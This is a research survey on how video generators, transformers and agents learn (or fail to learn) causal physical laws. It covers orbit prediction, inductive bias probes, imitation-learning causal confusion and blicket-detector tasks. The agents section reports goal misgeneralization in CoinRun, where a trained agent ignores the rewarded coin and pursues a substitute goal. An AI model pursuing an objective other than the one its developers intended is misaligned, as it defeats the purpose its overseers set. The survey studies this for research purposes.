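No push to the left made a ball roll right, so the effect depends on the direction of the push. But the last row shows that the edits are crude. Those balls were already rolling left, and a leftward push often degraded their motion so much that the tracking program could no longer classify it as leftward.

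Kneifl and colleagues could not steer any other quantity, and they point out that their readouts detect physical states, not whether the model applies the laws that connect them. Editing mass could test whether it applies one such law. In the earlier collision, a 1 kg striker hits a 3 kg target that looks the same. If an edit changed the model's internal value for the striker's mass to 3 kg without changing the picture, the generated striker should stop instead of rebounding.

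Experiments on video encoders, which represent videos without generating them, suggest why such edits are hard. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* that the direction of motion is spread over dozens of dimensions. Steering along about 20 readouts at once reduced the error of a separate readout from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. Because the effect was measured only on a readout, the result doesn't show whether such an edit would change what happens in a generated video. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) has the same limitation. It pushes an encoder towards "possible" or "impossible" and changes its later predictions without producing any frames.

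Joseph and colleagues also found that the dimensions encoding direction barely overlap with those that distinguish possible from impossible events. A physics engine would use the same variables to track direction and to determine whether an event is possible. These encoders seem to use separate representations for the two tasks, so editing an object's direction might not change the model's judgement of whether its path is possible.

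## Models trained in small worlds with known laws

When a large video model generates a correct collision, its training data may have included an almost identical one, and outsiders rarely have the data to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model only on data from a small simulated world. They then know the world's law and every training example, so they can choose tests where memorised examples would not help.

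### Beyond the training range

In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained video diffusion models from scratch on three kinds of simulated motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding elastically, and a ball falling after a sideways launch. The training videos covered speeds from 1 to 4 and radii from 0.7 to 1.5, in the simulator's units. Tests outside these ranges varied the speed (up to 0.8 or from 4.5 to 6), the radius (from 0.3 to 0.6 or from 1.5 to 2), or both. The models received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

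For a ball at constant speed, the law is that the speed doesn't change. A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 on new cases within the training range, close to the measuring program's error of 0.010 on correct videos. Beyond that range, the model's error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data did not reliably reduce the error beyond the range. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 there when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos. Making the model larger did not help either. The encoder that compresses the videos does not explain these errors, because compressing and restoring correct videos barely changed the measured speeds.

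When Kang and colleagues left blocks of speed combinations out of the collision data, the model did well on the missing combinations only when training examples surrounded them. A wide enough gap in the middle can still cause errors. Models trained only on speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4 often made a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges. Narrowing the gap mostly solved this.

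The training videos are consistent with a law under which balls behave differently above a speed of 4. Many rules fit the data equally well, and a network's behavior outside the training range depends on which rule it has learned.

New combinations of familiar objects went better. Kang and colleagues used a simulator with eight types of objects, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four types in each scene. This gives 70 possible combinations, of which they kept ten for testing. People then judged whether the generated videos looked physically implausible:

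| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos grew along with the number of combinations, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from volume. Variety is the more likely explanation, since the results for familiar combinations hardly changed. The judgements are also lenient, because a video can look plausible and still show the wrong outcome.

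### Which features the model follows

Kang and colleagues also tested which feature a model keeps when two features of a new case match different training examples. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it blue balls and red squares. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape, so a blue ball turned into a blue square right after the frames the model was given. Similar tests with other pairs of features suggested that models prioritise colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. The order of size and velocity is the least certain, because the model usually kept both.

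The test of colour against velocity is the most relevant to causal structure. In training, blue balls were fast and red balls were slow. Given three opening frames of a slow blue ball, the model made it move much faster than in those frames. A slow red ball and a slow blue ball are an expected-no-change pair, since colour has no effect on motion. The model failed this pair even though the opening frames showed the correct speed, so it relied on the association between colour and speed that the experimenters had created in the training data.

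Kang and colleagues suggest that the ranking reflects how many pixels would have to change. Turning a ball into a square alters only the edges, while recolouring it alters nearly every pixel. They tested this with blue balls and red rings, where a change of shape also alters many pixels. Colour no longer always took priority over shape, and a red ring sometimes became a blue ring. The ranking is therefore not a fixed property of video models.

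They conclude that the models imitate the most similar training cases instead of learning general rules. In another experiment, a model trained only on fast balls generated slow balls that moved too fast. When the training data also included mirrored videos, slow balls sometimes reversed direction after the opening frames. Imitating the nearest velocity doesn't explain this, because a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. The model may instead be matching how the frames look, since a slow ball hardly moves in three frames.

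All of this evidence comes from generated videos, so the models' hidden states might still contain physical information that the output doesn't show, as in the larger models that Esmati and colleagues tested.

### From orbits to forces

A model might also predict well within its training range without learning anything it can use for other tasks. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also accounts for many other kinds of motion.

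Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so predicting a planet's next position worked like predicting the next word. The transformer's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in new systems. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planet stays where it is.

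They then fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further) to predict the gravitational force on a planet. For our solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the positions, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the transformer's predictions produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The same method found the correct law every time from the predictions of a simple reference model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

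Vafa and colleagues infer that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same test set. The varying formulas show that no short formula describes the network's predictions well, but they don't show that the network switches between laws.

The reference model also had an advantage, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from its positions. But missing information doesn't explain the whole failure. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the planet's mass didn't matter. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal both masses. The resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), is still wrong, although it correctly makes the force weaken with distance.

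### The inductive bias probe

One failed task could be bad luck, so Vafa and colleagues developed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines which rules a model tends to learn from a few examples. The test requires a proposed world model that assigns a state to every input. For a board game, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The procedure for states that can be listed is:

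1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 inputs with the labels of their states.
3. Record the copy's predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

Suppose a walker starts at the left end of a line with five positions. The inputs "right" and "right, right, left" both lead to the second position. If a model learns that "right" has the label 1, it should also predict 1 for "right, right, left", provided that it keeps track of the position. The probe has two scores:

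- R-IB = how often the predictions agree for two inputs with the same state
- D-IB = 1 − how often the predictions agree for two inputs with different states

A model that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and zero on D-IB, so both scores are needed. Two different states get the same random label half the time, so even a perfect model would make the same prediction for both states in half of such pairs. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

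For planets, the state is a list of numbers, and the labels are simple numerical functions of it. The probe measures how similar the transformer's predictions are across states and compares this with the same measure for a reference model that receives the state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The table shows some results for the walker and Othello. LSTM and Mamba are networks that read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of it.

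| | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba, trained | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The trained networks' top predictions were legal moves at least 99% of the time, but their scores were well below 1. Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tend to group boards by which moves are legal. The trained transformer had a D-IB of 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstructions often had some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves.

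This result need not conflict with the Othello-GPT experiments, where editing the internal board changed the predicted moves. A network can compute the board to predict moves and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

The probe's practical value depends on whether its scores predict how well a network learns new tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained the Othello networks to answer three questions about the board, such as which player has more discs. They report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 between the results and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), which they take to mean that networks with better scores learn new tasks better, but they omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with a higher ratio tended to do worse.

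The ratio itself is part of the problem. Random guessing earns a perfect D-IB, which makes the ratio extremely large. One untrained network has a ratio of about 23, while all the others are below 5. The individual scores can also mislead. The untrained transformer did at least as well as the trained one on both Othello scores. But after both had learned to identify which player had more discs, the initially untrained one was right 75.4% of the time and the other 95.6%. Training had evidently given the transformer useful information about the board that the probe missed.

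### Kepler's solution or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer failed with planets and changed three things about its training.

They started with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that is random at first, so it has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had trained, a linear readout of these lists explained only 86% of the variation in position. If the bins are weighted equally, this corresponds to a typical error of about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. In experiments with simple waves, fewer bins and more data both improved the learned map of positions. Doubling the number of bins meant that slightly more than twice as much data was needed to learn an equally good map.

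Liu and colleagues probably overstate their case when they argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances, let alone forces. The original transformer predicted positions very precisely, so it must have been able to use them in some form, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it could have stored the map nonlinearly.

They next removed the bins and used the coordinates directly. Small errors then accumulated as the model predicted further ahead, and planets crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the model more robust. With a well-chosen amount of noise, it made more accurate predictions than the best models with bins, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, it could do worse than models with bins when there was a lot of data, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

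Even so, this model did not arrive at Newton's solution. That required the third change, which was to limit how many past positions the model could use. In Newtonian mechanics, two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one. The table shows how much of the variation in different quantities a linear readout could explain:

| Positions available to the model | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
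|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a model given two positions calculates forces, as Newton did, while a model given 100 fits an ellipse, as Kepler did.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the first two changes because it rests on readouts alone. Liu and colleagues did not edit the hidden states or repeat the tests that the original transformer failed. Their task was also easier. Every planet orbited the same star, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position, and the model never had to infer the star's mass. Both models also had access to both kinds of information, because two positions a known time apart also determine the ellipse. The models differ in which quantities are easy to read from the network, and 90% is still a high score.

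A counterfactual probe could show how the models use this information. Suppose a planet moves in a circle at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1, in units where the star's pull at that distance is also 1. Halfway through the sequence, a push raises its speed to 1.2 without changing its direction. The planet should then follow an ellipse that reaches a distance of about 2.6. Both orbits are within the range that Liu and colleagues used for training, so only the switch between them is new. After the push, a model that fits one ellipse to all the past positions would make errors that a model calculating the force from recent positions would avoid. However, the model with two positions might pass because its input no longer includes the old orbit, so a full test would also have to change the star's mass.

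Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and next-token prediction and repeated a version of the force test. They scored predicted force directions by the cosine of the angle to the true direction, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. A plain transformer averaged 0.337. Another version predicted positions relative to the star and also learned how its own hidden states change over time. It averaged 0.544, although its pretraining included no information about forces. When they doubled the star's mass without further training, the two scores fell to 0.271 and 0.413, even though the direction of the force depends only on the positions. They pretrained each version only once, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

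Liu and colleagues made forces much easier to read from their models by changing the inputs and the number of visible positions, while still training the models to predict the next position. The original failure therefore doesn't show that prediction is the wrong training goal. But the model that saw 100 positions and learned ellipses made better long-range predictions than the model that saw two and learned Newtonian forces, so for undisturbed orbits the training goal gives no reason to prefer forces. Which solution a network learns depends on its architecture and on whether the training data include cases where the two solutions give different predictions.

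### Counterfactuals from examples in a prompt

The experiments so far test whether a network learns one fixed law. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks to infer a new law from each prompt and use it to answer a strict counterfactual question. Each prompt contains pairs of numbers that follow y = βx + u, where the slope β is the same for every pair in the prompt and the noise u differs from pair to pair. The prompt then identifies one pair, and the network has to predict what its y would have been with a different x.

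Suppose β is 2 and the pairs are (1, 2.5), (3, 7) and (4, 7.5). The noise in the second pair is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, so if x had been 5 in that pair, y would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. In the third pair, where the noise is −0.5, y would have been 9.5. A network that ignored the noise would answer 10 for both pairs, which is correct on average but wrong for each of them.

The network can also get the answer without calculating the noise separately:

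new y = old y + β × (new x − old x)

Miller and colleagues prove a more general version of this for any relationship in which the observed values determine the noise. Counterfactual reasoning then reduces to finding the right pair, copying its values and applying a function estimated from the other pairs.

A transformer similar to GPT-2 learned the task almost perfectly and needed fewer examples than three recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step. The recurrent networks learned it too. Miller and colleagues then varied the transformer and its training data:

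- **Attention:** Transformers with only attention layers learned the task, though less accurately than the full network. Without attention, a transformer did no better than always guessing the average.
- **Depth:** With eight attention heads in total, spreading them over more layers reduced the error. This was also true without the other layers, so it wasn't just a result of having more of those.
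- **Data diversity:** Errors fell as the training prompts covered a wider variety of slopes and noise distributions. This also helped when the test prompts drew on these settings in different proportions from the training prompts.

The result for attention is almost inevitable, because only attention moves information between positions in a transformer. Without it, the network can't combine the question with the examples. The recurrent networks succeeded, so attention isn't necessary if a network has another way to carry information forward. The results for depth and diversity are more informative, and the effect of diversity resembles what Kang and colleagues found for new combinations of objects.

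Miller and colleagues also trained networks on simulated populations of predators and prey. The networks had to predict how the populations would have changed from a different starting point with the same random disturbances. All the architectures did about equally well.

This success is consistent with the theorem that counterfactual questions can't be answered from observations alone, because the training data included the correct counterfactual answers and every prompt had the same causal structure, with x affecting y and no hidden common cause. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn the procedure under these conditions, but not that it would learn it from ordinary text.

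### From small worlds to large models

A failure in a small world shows that a model can predict accurately even if it has learned the law poorly, but it doesn't show how common this is in large models trained on varied data. Kang and colleagues' largest model had 456 million parameters and was trained only on moving shapes. Large video models are trained on many more kinds of motion, including many in which colour and speed are unrelated.

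In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether three pretrained video generators also imitate the nearest familiar case. They requested different values of quantities such as gravity and bounciness and measured the values in the generated videos. A generator that imitates familiar cases should respond to an extreme request with the closest common value. In two of the generators, the random seed affected the measured value more than the request did. For a thrown ball in CogVideoX-5B, the measured gravity differed between seeds but barely changed as the requested value went from 5 to 15 m/s².

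This pattern doesn't match nearest-case imitation, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of imitation. Khanbayov and Kurban don't know the training data, so they had to guess which values were familiar to the generators. They point out that their simple scenes are unlike anything the generators saw in training. The generators may also have ignored the request.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, combine the two approaches by fine-tuning six large pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos, each showing an object hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models receive the ceiling's movement and must generate the object's swing. The training rewards only accurate video and never refers to a physical law.

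Before this training, none of the models could generate a normal swing. Afterwards, Li, Wang and colleagues halved, replaced or stopped the shaking midway through a video, a kind of change that appeared in none of the training examples. Wan2.2 responded accurately in 60 of 63 cases, four other models in 53 to 63, and SANA-Video in 27. Five of the six also reproduced the subtle effect of release angle, which makes a pendulum released at 60° take about 7% longer per swing than one released at 10°. This effect accounted for less than 1% of the squared movement in the training videos, so copying the typical swing would not have reproduced it.

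These results show that large video models can learn more than Kang and colleagues' experiments suggest, but the unfamiliar values tested were closer to the training range. Li, Wang and colleagues trained on pendulums with effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres and tested lengths of 0.70 to 1.76 metres. The time per swing depends on the square root of the length, so it was at most about 8% outside the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues tested speeds up to 50% above their training range. Training a network from scratch on the same 5,206 videos would help to show how much of the success comes from pretraining.

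The pendulum experiment also produced a failure that could be mistaken for not having learned the law. Given a single frame of an object at 60°, HunyuanVideo-1.5 left it motionless in the air. Given two seconds of a real swing that ended in the same position, it continued the swing correctly, including the longer period. The model had learned how a pendulum moves but couldn't apply this from a still image. Kang and colleagues' models are less likely to have had this problem, since they were given three opening frames, which showed how fast the ball was moving.

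## Agents: moving the goal, changing the action, changing the rules

An agent that gets a cause wrong does the wrong thing, which affects everything it observes afterwards, whereas a video model that gets a cause wrong produces a wrong clip. Each of an agent's actions is an intervention, so it can run its own experiments. Testers can also separate two things that always occurred together in training and see which one the agent follows.

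### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on this game by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward. Only the coin gave a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

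At least three rules fit every training level:

| Learned rule | Coin at the end (training) | Coin moved | End wall made passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Goes wherever the coin is |
| Go to the end wall | Gets the coin | Goes to the wall | Stays at the wall |
| Go right | Gets the coin | Goes to the wall | Passes through the wall |

Moving the coin provides evidence against the first rule but can't distinguish between the other two. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so "go right" describes its behaviour best.

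An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could come from avoiding hazards more skilfully rather than from seeking the coin.

The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the agent's estimate of what leads to reward was wrong, as well as its movements. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall that the actor ran through, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

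Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. Breaking the coincidence between the coin and the end of the level was enough, even though most positions were still new. In a similar maze game, where a mouse looks for cheese, the agent needed more variety in training. It kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared in quite a large area around it.

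Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a preference rather than a mistake, because nothing in the agent's training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The video models that Kang and colleagues trained also favoured colour over shape.

### The brake light

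Agents that learn by copying an expert can confuse a cause with its effect. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from recordings of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but it also predicts that the driver will be braking in the next frame.

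Suppose a driver brakes ten times in a 1,000-frame recording, for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will match the driver in 980 frames, missing only the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. But if this network controls the car, it never brakes, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

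A tester could reveal this by switching the light on by hand while the road is clear, because the network would brake and the expert would not. Testing the network on more recordings would not reveal it, because the network would be about 98% accurate on those too.

De Haan and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same trap. They trained networks to imitate experts in two control tasks and three Atari games, with or without information about the expert's previous action. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on new recordings. But when they took control, those that had seen the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the networks given the previous action played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions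 better.

De Haan and colleagues also cite results from a driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted recorded driving better than one that did not. When it drove the simulated car, it covered about half the distance (145 versus 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 versus 3.4), although collision counts varied widely.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions earlier work that attributes such failures to feedback instead of causal confusion. On this view, an agent's small errors lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors. The two explanations are compatible. In the example with the light, the network relies on the wrong signal, and feedback from its actions turns a 2% error into a complete failure to brake.

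De Haan and colleagues' remedy uses the agent's ability to intervene. They trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Since n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, too many to try, they tested a sample in the environment and used the rewards to estimate which inputs to keep. On the two control tasks, this found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number. The method works less well if each input mixes several factors, because hiding an input then removes useful information too.

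Current robots still have this problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* describes general-purpose robot controllers that associate actions with a particular camera position and ignore the instruction, and others that barely respond to changes in an instruction's wording. It notes that each case has needed its own fix, except when an expert corrects the robot as it learns, which is expensive.

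### Finding out what turns the machine on

In the experiments so far, researchers designed the interventions, but in other tests the agent designs them. Many of these tests use the "blicket detector", which comes from research on children. A machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an AND rule, all of them must be on the machine. The agent tries different combinations, then says which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

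*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game with four or eight objects. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, identified OR rules reliably but struggled with AND rules. The gap appeared across model families, sizes and prompt styles, and performance was worse with more objects. Human adults have a similar bias towards OR, but children do not.

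AND rules are not inherently harder to discover. Suppose there are four objects, and A and B are the blickets:

| Objects on the machine | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | On | Off |
| B | On | Off |
| C | Off | Off |
| D | Off | Off |
| B, C, D | On | Off |
| A, C, D | On | Off |
| A, B, D | On | On |
| A, B, C | On | On |

If the rule is OR, the first four tests are enough to identify the rule and the blickets. If it is AND, they leave 11 possible sets of blickets. The last four tests identify the rule and the blickets under AND but leave 11 possible sets under OR. An agent that starts by testing single objects will therefore find OR rules faster, and one that starts by removing single objects from the full set will find AND rules faster. All eight tests together identify either rule.

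Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave this four-object task to adults and six language models. An answer counted as correct only if both the blickets and the rule were right:

| | Correct, OR rule | Correct, AND rule | Average tests when correct, AND rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% | 13.8 |
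| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% | 12.0 |
| Adults | 94% | 67% | 11.2 |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the best people on AND rules. But they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult on both rules. The exact percentages for models are uncertain because each comes from only six pairs of blickets, tested four times.

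They also suggest that AND rules take more tests because there is a larger number of simpler explanations to rule out. Given the symmetry in the table above, this is true only for someone who starts with single objects or thinks from the start that OR is more likely.

With AND rules, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right blickets, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. Samiei and colleagues say that language models don't consistently gain from choosing their own interventions, but in all 288 model trials the model chose the tests. Giving a model the record of another agent's tests would provide the missing comparison. It would also help show whether a model fails because it chooses uninformative tests or because it draws the wrong conclusion from good ones.

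GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having models list many hypotheses, giving each one equal weight, and telling the models to choose actions that would eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses at the start, the models did as well on AND rules as on OR rules, even with eight objects. This suggests the models could handle AND rules but rarely considered them unprompted. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that models succeed more often when they choose tests that could prove their current guess wrong.

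The basic task has become too easy for some newer agents. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), every agent scored 100% on the original conditions in every run. The extended version has five objects and a limit of 75 steps, which is enough to try every combination, although the paper describes it as too few. Each step adds or removes one object and shows the result, so 31 steps in the right order cover all 31 combinations. An agent could pass by trying them all and comparing the results with each possible rule. With eight objects there are 255 combinations, so an agent limited to 75 steps would have to choose which ones to test.

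More realistic tasks also involve unreliable data. The games in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) include measurement errors, hidden common causes and biased samples. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tests whether GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 can work out which variables affect which others. One baseline uses experiments, which can settle the direction of a link. It first runs a standard algorithm to find variables that are linked in observational data, then sets one of them to 3 units above its average. If a linked variable's average shifts by more than 0.5, the baseline records that the first variable affects the second. Baselines are needed for comparison because even random guesses can score well above zero. On this benchmark, random guesses scored 23.6% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false links, and 16.9% when the networks had fewer links.

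### One scene, two actions

Someone choosing between two actions needs to know how they compare in the same situation. The robot clips in *What-If World* test whether existing models get such comparisons right. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues presented *WhatIf*, a method for building a robot model that is meant to get them right. They describe experiments to test the method but report no results, so their work is not yet evidence that it works.

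The method separates three questions, one for each of Pearl's levels. Suppose a robot's records come from an operator who pushed heavy blocks hard and light blocks gently:

- Prediction: how far do blocks move after a hard push in the records? Not very far, because those blocks were heavy.
- Intervention: how far would this block move if the robot pushed it hard? The model estimates the block's mass from everything it observed before the push.
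- Counterfactual: the robot pushed gently and the block moved 5 cm. How far would it have moved with a hard push? The model can now also use the 5 cm to estimate the mass, the friction and any random disturbance.

For each alternative action, *WhatIf* keeps these estimates fixed and recomputes which objects touch. Pushing a red block into a blue one affects both, but if the robot grasps the red block instead, the blocks may never collide, and the blue one should stay where it is.

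Using the same estimated circumstances for both actions also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a robot can push a block in two ways, and for each push the distance the block moves has a standard deviation of 10 cm across situations. If a planner simulates each push in a separate random situation, the difference between the two distances has a variance of 100 + 100 = 200. If it simulates both pushes in the same situation and the distances have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 200 − 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 20. The planner needs a tenth as many simulations for the same precision. Using one random seed for both videos in a pair has a similar purpose.

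Yang and colleagues also want the robot to avoid switching to an action that is better on average but often worse in the same situation. The robot's records can't show how often that happens, as with the collisions in the first section, so *WhatIf* has to rely on assumptions about how actions and circumstances interact. During training, it also checks that changing the action and then changing it back recovers the original outcome, but a model with the wrong assumptions could pass that check too. A simulator that can repeat the same situation with another action could test the assumptions directly.

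*CounterScene* is also a method, in this case for creating dangerous traffic scenes to test self-driving cars. Jing, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CounterScene*, start with a recorded scene in which nothing goes wrong and look for the road user whose caution keeps it safe. If two paths cross, the danger score is

relative speed / (difference in arrival times + 0.5).

A car with a relative speed of 10 m/s that arrives 2 seconds after the self-driving car scores 10 / 2.5 = 4. A car with a relative speed of 12 m/s that arrives 5.5 seconds later scores 2. The method would pick the first car, steer it towards the crossing point and reduce the gap in arrival times. A generative model then determines how everyone else reacts.

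This raised the collision rate to 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method, and the movements were slightly closer to recorded traffic. Because the method explicitly pushes the two cars towards each other, the higher rate shows that it produces more dangerous scenes, but not that the model accurately predicts how real drivers would react. In Pearl's terms, this is an intervention rather than a strict counterfactual, because the method doesn't infer hidden circumstances from what happened in the recording.

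We can also keep the agent fixed and change the situation. Pona and colleagues describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what the same agent would have done if it had met a lion. A method that works with individual words makes option 2 more likely again, even if option 2 now means facing the lion. Their method first classifies the original choice as cautious, then makes the cautious options more likely in the new situation. This helps predict an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't test the agent's knowledge of bears or lions.

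### When a causal model helps an agent

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2027) tests whether language-model agents do better with a correct causal model of their environment. The agents use several connected systems, such as payment and delivery. Deliveries might follow payment updates only because staff update the payment for orders that are ready to send. An agent that sees this pattern would then be wrong to expect that updating a payment will trigger a delivery.

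One simulation varied the strength of a hidden factor that misleads a model trained on observations. This model's average squared error rose from 0.043 without the factor to 16.3 at full strength, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at about 0.04. The causal model's advantage shrank by about half when the agent could observe a good indicator of the hidden factor. These results follow almost directly from how the simulation works, but they show that causal knowledge should matter most when the hidden factor is strong and the agent has no good indicator of it.

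The tests with language-model agents are more informative. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text game, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The "sequence" agent predicts what comes next from past records. Causal Compose, the method that Song and Cai propose, infers causal links from the effects of earlier actions, then uses them to check each action before the agent takes it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

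| | ALFWorld | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| Sequence | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Correlations | 35.1 | 43.9 | 21.9 |
| True causal structure | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| Causal Compose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Knowing the true causal structure helped the agent in the shop but made almost no difference in ALFWorld, where the agent completed one more task out of 134 than it did with no world model. For the airline, the agent did worse with the true structure than with the sequence model. Causal Compose did best in all three, even though its causal links can't be more accurate than the true ones, so its advantage must come from how the agent uses the information, or from chance.

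Chance could play a large part in these results. Several of the shop and airline scores, including both for the true structure, are multiples of 1/21. If each domain had 21 tasks, the sequence agent completed only two more airline tasks than the agent with the true structure. Song and Cai caution against treating such results as precise rankings. They also emphasise the improvement over the sequence agent, which did worse in ALFWorld and the shop than an agent with no world model.

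How the causal information is presented seems to matter a great deal. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal while keeping the causal information the same raised the success rate of agents with the true causal structure from 45% to 75%, and of agents with inferred links from 45% to 60%. Song and Cai conclude that causal knowledge helps when an agent can act on it at the moment of decision. But they report this comparison only for agents that had causal information, and a reminder of the goal might help any agent. Running the same test with the sequence agent would show whether causal knowledge contributes to the gain.

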